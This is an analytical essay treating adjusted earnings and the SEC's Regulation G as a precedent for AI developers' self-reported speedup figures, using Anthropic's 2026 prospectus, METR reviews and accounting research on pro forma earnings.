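# Unaudited Performance Figures in Finance as a Precedent for AI Speedup Figures

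## What unaudited performance figures are, and why AI speedup figures resemble them

An unaudited performance figure is a number that a company publishes about its performance, using its own definition and without an auditor's opinion. The best-known example is adjusted earnings, which a company calculates by starting from the profit in its accounts and leaving some items out. Counts of users or customers are another example. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar numbers. An AI speedup figure is a developer's published number for how much of its research or engineering AI does, or how much faster AI makes that work.

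Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a company's reported result depends on which items are left out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as a company does before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss arose because Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the liability recorded for them grew as the company's value rose. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the changes in value of these notes and similar instruments at $72.4 billion. Without those changes, the loss is about $8.4 billion, which is an adjusted-earnings figure. The operating loss, which excludes financing items and taxes, was $693 million.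 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic stated that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is an AI speedup figure because the company offers it as proof that Claude amplifies its employees' work.

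A reader can find both numbers behind the $8.4 billion in the accounts and redo the subtraction, but cannot check the judgement about whether charges of this kind will come back and whether other items deserve the same treatment. Readers have no such calculation to redo for the 45. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also does not disclose how much of the code reaches production without human rework. It acknowledges that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

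### What an audit covers

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that tests a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position and results fairly, in all material respects, under a set of accounting rules. In the United States those rules are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). "Material" means large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Working from samples, the auditor confirms balances with banks, traces entries to invoices and contracts, and challenges management's estimates. It offers reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, and does not judge whether the shares are a good buy.

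Much of what a company publishes falls outside the audit. US auditors read the rest of an annual report for material inconsistencies with the financial statements, but they do not have to test it. That reading would not catch a wrong count of code, because the statements contain nothing to compare it with. Quarterly and half-year accounts usually get a lighter review, mostly enquiries and comparisons, so a figure can follow GAAP and still be unaudited. *Alternative Performance Measures* (Herr, Lorson and Pilhofer, 2022), a review of some 400 publications, describes adjusted earnings as voluntary and generally unaudited.

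Including a figure in an SEC filing does not mean that anyone has independently checked it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The company is legally liable for material falsehoods in it, which gives the figure of 45 more weight than the same number in a blog post. But liability depends on whether a statement is false or misleading, and a loosely defined multiple is hard to prove false.

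### Three kinds of figure

Companies calculate GAAP figures, such as revenue or net loss, under rules they did not write. They still have to use judgement, as the valuation of Anthropic's notes shows, but they all have to do so within the same rules.

A non-GAAP measure begins with a GAAP figure and adds or removes items:

adjusted earnings = GAAP earnings + excluded expenses − excluded gains

Companies typically exclude items they regard as unusual, non-recurring or outside their main business, and sometimes any item that involves no cash. Even familiar measures are calculated in different ways. For earnings before interest and taxes, Herr and colleagues note that some companies add back only the interest they pay, while others also deduct the interest they receive. When management chooses the exclusions, outsiders can seldom follow the calculation without a reconciliation, a table that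 shows item by item how the adjusted figure differs from the nearest GAAP figure. Regulation G, a 2003 US rule, requires this table.

An operating metric can't be reconciled to the accounts, because it doesn't derive from them. One example is Anthropic's count of customers who pay it $100,000 or more a year, which rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. Some figures combine different kinds of measure. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from an amended filing, that the value of Claude usage inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Nobody bought that usage, so it isn't counted in revenue. The personnel expenses exclude pay in shares, which lowers the total and can only make the date when usage value first exceeded it earlier.

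AI speedup figures belong with the operating metrics, but most of them are harder to check. Anyone with the billing records could check a customer count. A claim that AI makes people several times more productive compares their output with what they would have produced without AI, which no one can look up in a record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll in which 130 of the company's research employees made this comparison, and their median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it. Adjusted earnings are also hypothetical, since they show profit as if certain costs had never arisen, but those costs are recorded amounts.

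### The four choices a company keeps

A company that defines its own figure chooses what to count. It can include or exclude restructuring costs when it calculates adjusted earnings, or experimental scripts when it tallies AI-written code. It also chooses the baseline. Anthropic reports the same eightfold rise in code per engineer relative to 2021–2025 in one passage and relative to 2024 in another, although it says output had already begun to rise in 2025.

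The company also decides when to change a metric's definition and when to stop reporting it. Unless it restates earlier years under the new definition, readers cannot tell how much of the reported growth came from the business and how much from the change. A listed company must report its revenue even in a bad year, but it can drop an operating metric, and readers may take several quarters to notice.

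These freedoms make selection likely even among honest companies. Suppose a developer tracks ten measures of its progress, each equal to the true rate plus an independent random error of the same typical size. If it publishes whichever measure is highest, the published figure will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, without any falsification. The errors will be different a year later, so the chosen measure will probably no longer be so far above the true rate. A company that keeps using it will report disappointing growth, while one that switches to the new highest measure will keep the inflated margin. Selection alone therefore explains why a figure is too high and why a company switches measures, but not why the gap between the figure and the true rate keeps widening. For that, the company would have to search among more and more measures, or its staff would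 have to start working towards the measure itself.

Outsiders can infer little from an AI developer's silence, because they rarely know what it measured but didn't publish. Economists' standard argument that selective disclosure won't last depends on investors knowing which figures a company has. Investors can then assume the worst about any figure it withholds, so every company except the worst gains by publishing.

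A more favourable explanation for why managers publish their own figures is that they know things the accounts do not show. A manager can tell which costs will recur, and earnings without the one-off items may predict next year's earnings better than GAAP earnings do. Herr and colleagues contrast this information motive with a strategic one, in which managers exclude mainly bad news and display the result more prominently than the GAAP figure, perhaps because their pay depends on the share price. Early studies suggested that adjusted figures help investors, but other work found that investors were misled. The reviewers think that both motives are probably present, in proportions that vary by company and period, and that outsiders can hardly tell them apart.

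The AI figures show traces of the information motive too. Anthropic writes that its eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and it expects that the real effect in March was somewhat below its staff's fourfold estimate. A company that only wanted to impress people would have little reason to say so. Still, the article's opening gives the eightfold figure without the caveat, which comes much later.

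### The path to be tested

The history of company-defined figures in finance suggests that AI speedup figures may develop in three stages. This is a hypothesis, so each stage should be tested with evidence that could count against it.

| Stage | Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | The figure rises faster than what it stands for | Its gap from an independent measure of the same thing widens over several periods | The two move together, or the company's figure runs lower |
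| Redefinition | The definition, baseline or headline measure changes | A new measure replaces one that had slowed, and the old series disappears | The company reports one series on the same terms through good and bad periods |
| Standardization | Outsiders fix the definition or the disclosure | A regulator or standard-setter binds several developers to one definition, or to one form of reconciliation | Each developer keeps its own definition and decides whether outsiders may look |

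Inflation is the hardest of these to establish because it requires a second measure of the same thing. The nearest candidate for a second measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

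The 12 describes one person's work and the 1.9 a whole company's progress, so the gap between them does not establish that the 12 is inflated. A researcher who finishes experiments faster may still wait for computing time or for a colleague's review. The 1.9 is also a single estimate for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the gap widened as the self-reports doubled, and the benchmark index behind it is Anthropic's own version of a public one. The polls are weaker still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff answered them on Slack with little effort and that METR treated them as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

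When a developer redefines its figure, the direction of the change matters. Moving to a stricter measure still deprives readers of the old series, but it isn't a sign that the developer is flattering its results. A switch is suspicious when it comes just as growth in the old measure slows. Publishing both measures side by side for about a year would settle most doubts.

Standardization can be partial. Regulation G standardizes the disclosure but lets each company define adjusted earnings. A developer's call for common reporting does not yet count as standardization. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories publish comparable measurements but concedes that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A single outside review by invitation does not count either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration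 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Still, the lack of a standard in 2026 is weak evidence that standardization will not come. The SEC first warned about unregulated performance measures in 1973, thirty years before Regulation G took effect.

### Incentives in both directions

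A company about to sell shares usually wants its adjusted earnings to look high, though a firm that fears a windfall tax or a price regulator may not. AI developers also have reasons to want their figures to look high. In its filing, Anthropic describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and tells investors that this is "further strengthening our leadership position". Mowshowitz reads the loop as the core of the business plan. The code figures also advertise Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic sells, and a laboratory that seems to be ahead will find it easier to recruit. The founders have personal money at stake too. Each of the seven intends to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, at an assumed price of $74 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

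The same speedup can also hurt the company. Anthropic concedes in the filing that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk, and a large enough figure invites regulation and frightens the public. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Rodriguez introduced METR's finding of a twofold speedup as perhaps the scariest AI report she had read. She also describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, so a figure just under two postpones the deadline for these measures.

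In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was able to read, was less firm. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic skewed the number, and its public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have left a different impression.

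Competition is another reason to publish less. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

Within three months, Anthropic gave investors a multiple of 45 and readers of its risk report a multiple below two. The two numbers measure different things and can both be accurate. But a test for inflation has to account for their different audiences, because a figure in a share offering is more likely to be too high, while one just below a safety threshold is more likely to be too low.

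## Adjusted earnings before 2003: what companies chose to leave out

In the 1990s, companies' own versions of their earnings were usually called pro forma earnings. Financial data firms published a similar figure called "Street" earnings, after Wall Street. A data firm such as I/B/E/S leaves out the items that most analysts covering a company leave out of their forecasts. Researchers often used Street earnings in place of the companies' own figures because they could download them for thousands of companies instead of reading press releases one by one.

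### How the practice spread

Until the 1980s, managers were wary of publishing earnings that departed from GAAP. Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors’ reliance*, suggest that managers feared sanctions from the SEC and lawsuits from investors who felt misled. The practice grew from the early 1990s, helped by cheap mass communication. In 2000, the SEC's chief accountant called these adjusted figures, known as pro forma earnings, "earnings before the bad stuff". Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003), in *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings*, collected 1,149 press releases with pro forma earnings from 1998 to 2000. Most came from service and high-technology companies, many of which reported losses under GAAP.

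There was no official count of the companies that left expenses out of their adjusted earnings, and the counts that exist are hard to compare. Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003), in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings*, found that Street and GAAP earnings differed in 35 percent of 143,462 company quarters between 1988 and 1999. Some of those differences come from analysts' choices rather than the company's. They also cite a Wall Street Journal count in which 300 of the S&P 500 companies left some GAAP expenses out of the earnings they published for the second quarter of 2001. Christensen and colleagues describe the practice as rare in those years. The two accounts may both be right, since the index covers only very large companies and there were thousands of smaller ones.

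Bradshaw and Sloan (2002), in *GAAP versus The Street*, found that over about twenty years Street and GAAP earnings came to differ sharply more often and by sharply larger amounts. They estimated that Street earnings were 17 to 21 percent above GAAP earnings in the last quarter of 1997, so exclusions made up about 15 to 17 cents of each dollar of Street earnings. The Wall Street Journal's figure for the 2001 quarter was 60 cents. Part of that jump reflects the 2001 recession, when companies wrote off many bad investments, and the newspaper may have calculated its figure differently.

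The gap between adjusted and GAAP earnings could have widened for more than a decade because companies were inflating their adjusted figures, or because GAAP earnings contained more and more genuine one-off charges. The second explanation is plausible because accounting rules require companies to record many losses as soon as they expect them but allow them to record most gains only later. HKUST (2017) describes research by Heflin, Hsu and Jin on this conservatism as a source of the gap. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing what companies left out and whether those costs recurred.

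### A charge left out and a gain left in

On 25 October 1999, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, a listed casino operator in Atlantic City, announced its third-quarter results. The SEC's *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc.* (2002) describes two unusual items in that quarter. The company had taken an $81.4 million charge for closing its Trump World's Fair property. It had also ended a restaurant's lease at its Taj Mahal casino and taken over the fittings, worth an estimated $17.2 million. It recorded that value as operating income, on its auditor's advice and in line with GAAP.

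In its press release, the company reported net income of $14.0 million, or $0.63 a share, before the one-time charge. It added that this beat the analysts' forecast of $0.54. It did not mention the gain of $17.2 million. A company can count or leave out each of the two items, so the same accounts yield four possible earnings figures:

| Closing charge | Restaurant gain | Net income | Per share | Against the forecast of $0.54 |
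|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Counted (GAAP) | −$67.4 million | −$3.04 | $3.58 below |
| Left out | Counted (press release) | $14.0 million | $0.63 | $0.09 above |
| Left out | Left out | $3.0 million | $0.14 | $0.40 below |
| Counted | Left out | −$78.3 million | −$3.53 | $4.07 below |

The SEC's order contains the first three results, and the fourth follows by subtraction. The gain raised net income by only $10.9 million, probably because outside partners owned part of the business. With ten optional items instead of two, a company could choose among 1,024 figures.

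Trump Hotels led with the highest of the four earnings figures. Analysts' forecasts generally exclude one-off items, so their $0.54 is best compared with $0.14, the result without either item. On that basis the company fell far short of the forecast and earned less than the $0.24 of a year earlier. Revenue rose 1.4 percent including the gain but would have fallen 2.9 percent without it.

The company printed the GAAP loss in the data attached to the release, so it concealed neither the charge nor the loss, but readers had no way to see the gain. Earlier releases had split revenue into casino, rooms, food and other, and the gain would have appeared under "other". For this quarter, the chief executive had ordered a shorter format with a single revenue line for each casino, similar to some competitors' format.

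The shares rose 7.8 percent that day. Analysts soon called to ask where the extra revenue had come from, and the finance chief told them. Deutsche Banc analysts had raised their full-year forecast after the release. On 28 October they cut it from a loss of $1.17 a share to a loss of $1.64, and the shares fell about 6 percent. A local newspaper ran the story the same day, so the correction may not have been due to the analysts alone. The misunderstanding lasted only three days, in part because the gain was already in the accounts and the company had to describe it in its next quarterly report.

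CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002) reported that this was the SEC's first case over pro forma figures. The SEC relied on the general ban on misleading investors. It argued that when a company says it has excluded a one-time item, readers assume that no other significant one remains in the figure. It did not object to leaving out the charge, and it conceded that the company's claims about margins and costs were nominally true. Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts settled without admitting or denying the findings. In a statement, the company attributed the release to a chief executive who had since left, said it had promptly corrected the matter and noted that it paid no fine. The correction was quick, but according to the order it began with the analysts' questions.

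### Whether the excluded costs came back

One enforcement case cannot show how common such choices were. Doyle and colleagues tested exclusions across their whole sample. Their reasoning was that if an excluded expense really is a one-off, it should not help to predict how much cash the company generates later. They estimated this equation:

future cash flow = a + b × adjusted earnings + c × exclusions + controls

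The controls are sales growth and accruals, the part of earnings that has not yet turned into cash. If exclusions are irrelevant, c is zero. For cash from operations over the following three years, b was 7.9 and c was −3.3. The value of b is high because a company that earns a dollar in one quarter tends to keep earning in the next twelve.

If two companies had the same adjusted earnings, the one that excluded a dollar more of expenses collected, on average, $3.33 less cash over three years. If it had counted that dollar as an ordinary expense, its adjusted earnings would have been a dollar lower, and the equation would have predicted $7.90 less cash. A dollar of excluded expenses therefore predicted about 42 percent as much lost cash as a dollar of counted expenses.

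This average combines two kinds of exclusion, as the fourth-quarter 2001 results of the telephone company AT&T show. The headline of AT&T's earnings release announced earnings of 5 cents a share, one cent above the forecast. Under GAAP the company had lost 39 cents a share, but the GAAP income statement did not appear until page 17. Of the 44 cents excluded, 18 were special items, which are unusual or non-recurring costs such as, in this case, severance pay. The other 26 cents included losses on stakes in other companies, losses on the sale of businesses, and a large component described only as "other".

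Across the whole sample, special items were generally unrelated to later cash flow, so it was reasonable to leave them out of a forecast. However, each dollar of other exclusions predicted $6.42 less cash over three years, almost as much as a dollar of expenses the company had counted. The widening gap between Street and GAAP earnings therefore came partly from legitimate exclusions and partly from inflated earnings, and a reader could not tell how much came from each without seeing the excluded items.

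Investors seem to have only partly noticed the problem. Share prices reacted less favourably to an announcement when exclusions were high, but not by enough. Doyle and colleagues calculated the return from buying the tenth of companies with the lowest other exclusions and betting against the tenth with the highest. It averaged 29.9 percent over three years and was positive in 10 of 11 years. If investors had fully understood the exclusions from the start, the strategy should have earned roughly nothing, unless the low-exclusion shares carried a risk that the study's controls missed.

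These results do not prove that managers set out to deceive, for two reasons. First, exclusions sometimes lowered earnings. In at least 25% of the quarters with any exclusions, Street earnings were lower than GAAP earnings by 3 cents a share or more. Second, the typical exclusion was small. The median was 1 cent a share and the mean was 10 cents, so a minority of large exclusions accounts for most of the gap between Street and GAAP earnings.

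The other reason is that the study uses Street earnings. Doyle and colleagues checked 50 press releases and found the Street figure displayed prominently in 48. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared Street figures with those in their own collection of releases, found a significant difference and concluded that using Street figures in place of the companies' own is problematic. Their criticism doesn't undermine the cash-flow result for the numbers that analysts and investors followed, but it makes it harder to say that managers alone chose what to exclude.

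### Choosing the benchmark and reaching the target

Better evidence on motives comes from when managers choose to make adjustments. Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, studied how companies present the previous year's earnings when they announce the current quarter's. Suppose a company earned $10 million a year ago, including $3 million from selling a building, and has now earned $8 million. Compared with $10 million, earnings fell by 20 percent. If the manager reminds readers of the sale, the benchmark becomes $7 million, and earnings rose by 14 percent. The reminder is fair because the sale will not recur, but a manager who wanted a fair comparison would mention a past loss on a building just as readily, even though that would raise the benchmark. Schrand and Walther found that managers were more likely to single out a past gain than a past loss.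 They also found signs that investors judged the new earnings against whichever benchmark the company supplied.

Companies can make this kind of selection without changing the current figure, so a reader who checks every exclusion in the latest quarter will miss it.

Black and Christensen (2009) examined companies' adjustments by type in *US Managers' Use of 'Pro Forma' Adjustments to Meet Strategic Earnings Targets*. Typical targets are the analysts' forecast, last year's earnings and a profit of at least zero. When GAAP earnings fell short, companies often reached the target on a pro forma basis by leaving out recurring costs such as research and development or depreciation. These costs are hard to defend as one-off items, because a company that stops spending on research or equipment will not keep its earnings for long.

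*The Relation Between Earnings Management and Non-GAAP Reporting* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2013; final version published in 2017) compared adjusted earnings with two kinds of earnings management that companies also use to reach a forecast. Managers can change the business itself, for example by postponing maintenance, or change the estimates in the accounts. The paper found that companies that met the forecast through strong operations alone used none of these methods. Companies that met it by managing GAAP earnings were less likely to publish an adjusted figure, while companies that had managed their earnings and still just missed were more likely to do so.

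The order is understandable because managers can postpone maintenance only during the quarter, and changing estimates risks an argument with the auditor. They can define an adjusted figure after they know the result, with almost no effort or risk. A wish to inform would not obviously produce this pattern, because one-off costs don't cluster in quarters when earnings fall just below the forecast.

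### What share prices can show

The case for adjusted earnings rests largely on how investors respond to them. Researchers calculate the earnings surprise, which is the published figure minus the forecast, and divide it by the share price. They then relate it to the share's return relative to the market, usually over the few days around the announcement. A coefficient of 2 means that a surprise worth 1 percent of the share price goes with a return 2 percentage points higher.

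Christensen and colleagues tabulate the early results. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated coefficients of 2.07 for pro forma surprises and 0.11 for GAAP surprises. They concluded that pro forma earnings were more informative and more permanent than GAAP operating earnings. For 1992 to 1997, Bradshaw and Sloan estimated coefficients of 1.82 for Street earnings and 0.96 for GAAP earnings.

In *Earnings Informativeness and Strategic Disclosure*, Lougee and Marquardt (2004) found a gap in the same direction, 0.60 against 0.21, in press releases from 1997 to 1999. They also found support for both motives for publishing pro forma earnings. Companies were more likely to publish them if their GAAP earnings had given investors little information, as can happen at young technology firms, but strategic considerations also mattered. Investors found the pro forma figure more useful where GAAP earnings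 were uninformative or where the company had no strategic reason to adjust. However, according to Doyle and colleagues, a 2002 draft of the paper found that pro forma earnings predicted the next quarter's operating cash flow no better than GAAP earnings did.

Critics soon raised a technical doubt about these comparisons. Analysts had been forecasting Street earnings, but researchers subtracted the same forecasts from GAAP earnings too. The resulting GAAP "surprise" included items that no one had tried to forecast, and this noise pushes a coefficient towards zero. *Another Look at GAAP versus The Street* (2006) investigated whether this mismatch could explain Bradshaw and Sloan's result. In *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research*, Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues (2018) used separate GAAP forecasts that had since become available. They found that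 measurement error made up 37 percent of the traditional GAAP surprises. After correcting for it, they still found a strong preference for non-GAAP earnings and considered the debate settled.

Theodore Christensen, who had co-written that paper as well as the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, reopened it in 2025. He and his new co-authors argue that the question of which figure investors respond to more is ill formed. Their argument starts from the fact that adjusted earnings are GAAP earnings plus the net expenses left out, which also holds for the surprises. A change in one of the three quantities therefore always comes with a change in at least one other. Many studies have estimated the following equation:

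return = a + b × adjusted surprise + c × GAAP surprise

The coefficient c measures the effect of a higher GAAP figure with the adjusted figure unchanged, which can only happen if the company leaves the extra income out of adjusted earnings. Likewise, b measures the effect of a higher adjusted figure with GAAP earnings unchanged, which can only happen if the company excludes more expenses. If the company earns an extra dollar and counts it in both figures, the response is b + c. Researchers nevertheless usually read c as the response to GAAP earnings and b as the response to adjusted earnings.

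| What happens | Response | Bradshaw and Sloan, 1992–1997 | Christensen and colleagues, 2003–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company earns an extra dollar and counts it | b + c | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| The company earns an extra dollar and leaves it out | c | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| The company excludes another dollar of expenses | b | 1.35 | 1.74 |

The two sets of estimates differ in their controls and in the period over which they measure returns, so the change between them is only suggestive. None of the three responses in either set is a response to GAAP earnings alone or adjusted earnings alone. To measure that, researchers would have to observe investors who had seen only one of the two figures, but since 2003, US companies that publish an adjusted figure have had to publish the GAAP figure with it.

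Leaving one of the figures out of the regression does not solve the problem. In Christensen and colleagues' sample of 55,917 company quarters, a regression on GAAP surprises alone gives a coefficient of 0.10. The coefficient is low because most of the variation in GAAP surprises comes from large exclusions, to which investors hardly react. It had made it look as if investors ignored GAAP earnings, when they responded strongly to the GAAP income that companies did not exclude.

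The objection is sound because it follows from arithmetic. It also applies to the cash-flow equation of Doyle and colleagues, but they asked only what an excluded dollar predicts when adjusted earnings are the same, and such an equation can answer that narrower question.

The interpretation of the new estimates is more debatable. Investors reacted almost as strongly to a dollar of adjusted earnings created by a larger exclusion as to a dollar the company had really earned. Christensen and colleagues infer that investors use both figures together and believe that the average manager correctly identifies the less relevant items. They note that professional analysts revise their forecasts in a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that naive investors alone explain the reaction.

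But the estimates would look much the same if investors took adjusted earnings at face value, and a three-day return cannot show whether that trust is justified. The three-year returns that Doyle and colleagues calculated are a better test. For the 1990s, they suggest that investors put too much trust in exclusions other than special items.

### A possible benefit for investment

Adjusted earnings might be useful even if they are biased. Chicago Booth Review's *Does Non-GAAP Reporting Increase Firm Value?* (2024) summarizes a study by Chicago Booth's Charles McClure and Anastasia Zakolyukina. They estimated a model in which a manager cares about the current share price and investors cannot fully see what the manager does.

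A large write-off makes GAAP earnings look bad. Because US rules treat most research spending as an immediate expense, the manager can raise that quarter's earnings by cutting research, even if the research would have paid off. If investors also see earnings without the write-off, the manager has less reason to cut. In the model, companies invest too little in intangible assets such as research and brands if they publish only GAAP earnings, and too much if they also publish adjusted earnings. Managers' freedom to inflate the adjusted figure makes the overinvestment worse.

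The overinvestment lowers a company's value by just under 1 percent, and a ban on misleading adjustments could recover at most that much. Yet companies that publish the biased figure alongside GAAP earnings are worth 3.4 percent more than they would be if they published only GAAP earnings.

These percentages are comparisons with a hypothetical world, and they depend on the model's assumption that bias comes only from short-term pressure on the share price. A higher company value also does not compensate an investor who bought shares at a price inflated by flattering earnings. Still, the result is more consistent with the cash-flow evidence than it first appears, because the benefit comes from excluding write-offs and similar charges. These are mostly special items, and excluding special items did not predict lower cash flow. A rule that let companies exclude only special items would preserve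 much of the benefit, but someone would have to decide case by case which costs qualify.

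## Regulation G and what companies did after it

Congress and the SEC required companies to show which costs they had left out of their adjusted earnings, but did not try to decide which costs they could leave out. Before this requirement, the SEC had only the general ban on misleading investors, and in December 2001 it warned companies that the ban covered pro forma earnings. In July 2002, after several large corporate scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of company reporting. Section 401(b) of the act ordered the SEC to write rules for figures that depart from GAAP. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) contains those rules and the reasons for them. The best known rule, Regulation G, took effect on 28 March 2003.

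### What a company has to show

Regulation G applies whenever a company that reports to the SEC publishes material information containing a non-GAAP measure, even on a call with analysts. The rule covers forecasts and past results, whether they measure earnings, cash flow or financial position. A company may not publish such a measure if a false statement or a missing fact makes it misleading. The company must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and reconcile the two.

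For AT&T's results of late 2001, a bare reconciliation would look like this:

| Item | Per share |
|---|---|
| GAAP loss | −$0.39 |
| Special items added back | +$0.18 |
| Other items added back | +$0.26 |
| Adjusted earnings | $0.05 |

Readers of these lines can see that the profit depends on 44 cents of exclusions, and can ask what makes up the 26 cents. The rule is more lenient with forecasts. A company may omit numbers it could not obtain without unreasonable effort, but it must identify what is missing and say how much it probably matters.

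The SEC expected each reconciliation to cost only $13, for half an hour of a junior accountant's time at $26 an hour, and estimated a total of about $1.1 million a year for some 14,000 public companies. Companies it consulted agreed that the cost was small for past results, because they usually had the GAAP figure at hand when they calculated the adjusted one.

Stricter rules apply to documents that companies file with the SEC, such as annual and quarterly reports. They come from Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of requirements for what companies disclose outside their financial statements. The GAAP figure must be at least as prominent as the adjusted one, and management must explain why it thinks the adjusted figure is useful to investors. A company also may not exclude an item from the adjusted figure as non-recurring, infrequent or unusual if a similar one occurred in the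 previous two years or is reasonably likely to occur in the next two.

The SEC had proposed stricter rules that would have required companies to file their earnings releases and banned adjusted earnings per share from filed documents. It dropped both proposals after commenters objected that the extra liability would make companies publish less and that investors would lose useful information. Companies now "furnish" the release to the SEC, which exposes them to less liability than filing it and exempts the release from the bans in Item 10(e).

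| Requirement | Any public statement | Earnings release | Filed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure must not mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest GAAP figure and reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GAAP figure at least as prominent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of why the measure is useful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-year test for "non-recurring" items | No | No | Yes |

The two-year test therefore does not cover the earnings release, although that is usually where investors first see the adjusted figure.

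### What the rule leaves to the company

Regulation G lets each company define its own measures, so two competitors can use the same name for different calculations. Both comply if each reconciles its own figure and neither figure misleads. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), the SEC staff's answers on how they interpret the rules, acknowledges that non-GAAP measures are not always comparable between companies.

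An auditor doesn't have to check the adjusted figure either. Item 10(e) forbids companies to put non-GAAP measures in their GAAP financial statements or the notes to them. The ban makes it harder to mistake an adjusted figure for a GAAP one, but it also keeps the figure out of the audited part of the report. The international standard IFRS 18 instead requires companies to put certain company-defined measures in an audited note.

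*The Impact of Constraining Auditor Behavior and Audit Committee Questioning on Non-GAAP* (Hale, 2020) reports an experiment in which senior executives prepared adjusted earnings after discussing GAAP questions with an auditor. Executives who had faced an inflexible auditor were more cautious with the adjusted figure too. Those who had faced a flexible one were more cautious if they expected questions from the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting. Some outside pressure may therefore restrain managers without a formal audit, although executives may behave differently when their own bonuses are at stake.

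The SEC also exempted operating metrics. It named unit sales and the numbers of employees, subscribers and advertisers as examples, along with ratios such as sales per square foot when the sales figure follows GAAP. A company's count of code written by AI would fall under the same exemption.

A reconciliation can also omit the item that misleads people. In the Trump Hotels case, it would have shown the closing charge, which the company had disclosed anyway, but not the gain from the restaurant lease. The gain was in both figures, and a reconciliation lists only the differences between them. Under the 2003 rules, the SEC would still have had to rely on the ban on misleading measures to object to that release.

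### What the staff loosened and tightened

The SEC's staff first published their current series of answers in January 2010, and several answers from that year gave companies more freedom. A company may publish a measure that its managers do not use. It may also disclose an adjusted version of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) that Item 10(e) would otherwise prohibit, if the terms of a major loan depend on that number. But a company that excludes anything beyond those four items must call the result something other than EBITDA, such as "Adjusted EBITDA".

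The May 2016 update mostly tightened the guidance. The staff warned that a measure can mislead if a company changes its adjustments between periods without explaining why, or if it removes one-off charges but keeps one-off gains, as Trump Hotels had done. According to *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures* (Jo and Yang, 2020), a company that puts adjusted earnings per share in a headline must now put the GAAP figure before it in the same headline.

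However, the SEC staff explained in an answer last revised in 2016 that the two-year test concerns how a company describes a cost. A retailer that closes shops every year may not call the closing costs non-recurring, but it may still leave them out of a measure if it describes them differently and the measure does not mislead.

In December 2022 the staff partly closed this gap. They had already warned against leaving out the normal, recurring cash expenses of running a business, and they now clarified that a cost can be recurring even if it arises only occasionally and irregularly. They also gave more examples of accounting that a company has tailored to itself, such as counting a whole subscription as revenue when billing the customer, although GAAP spreads the revenue over the subscription period.

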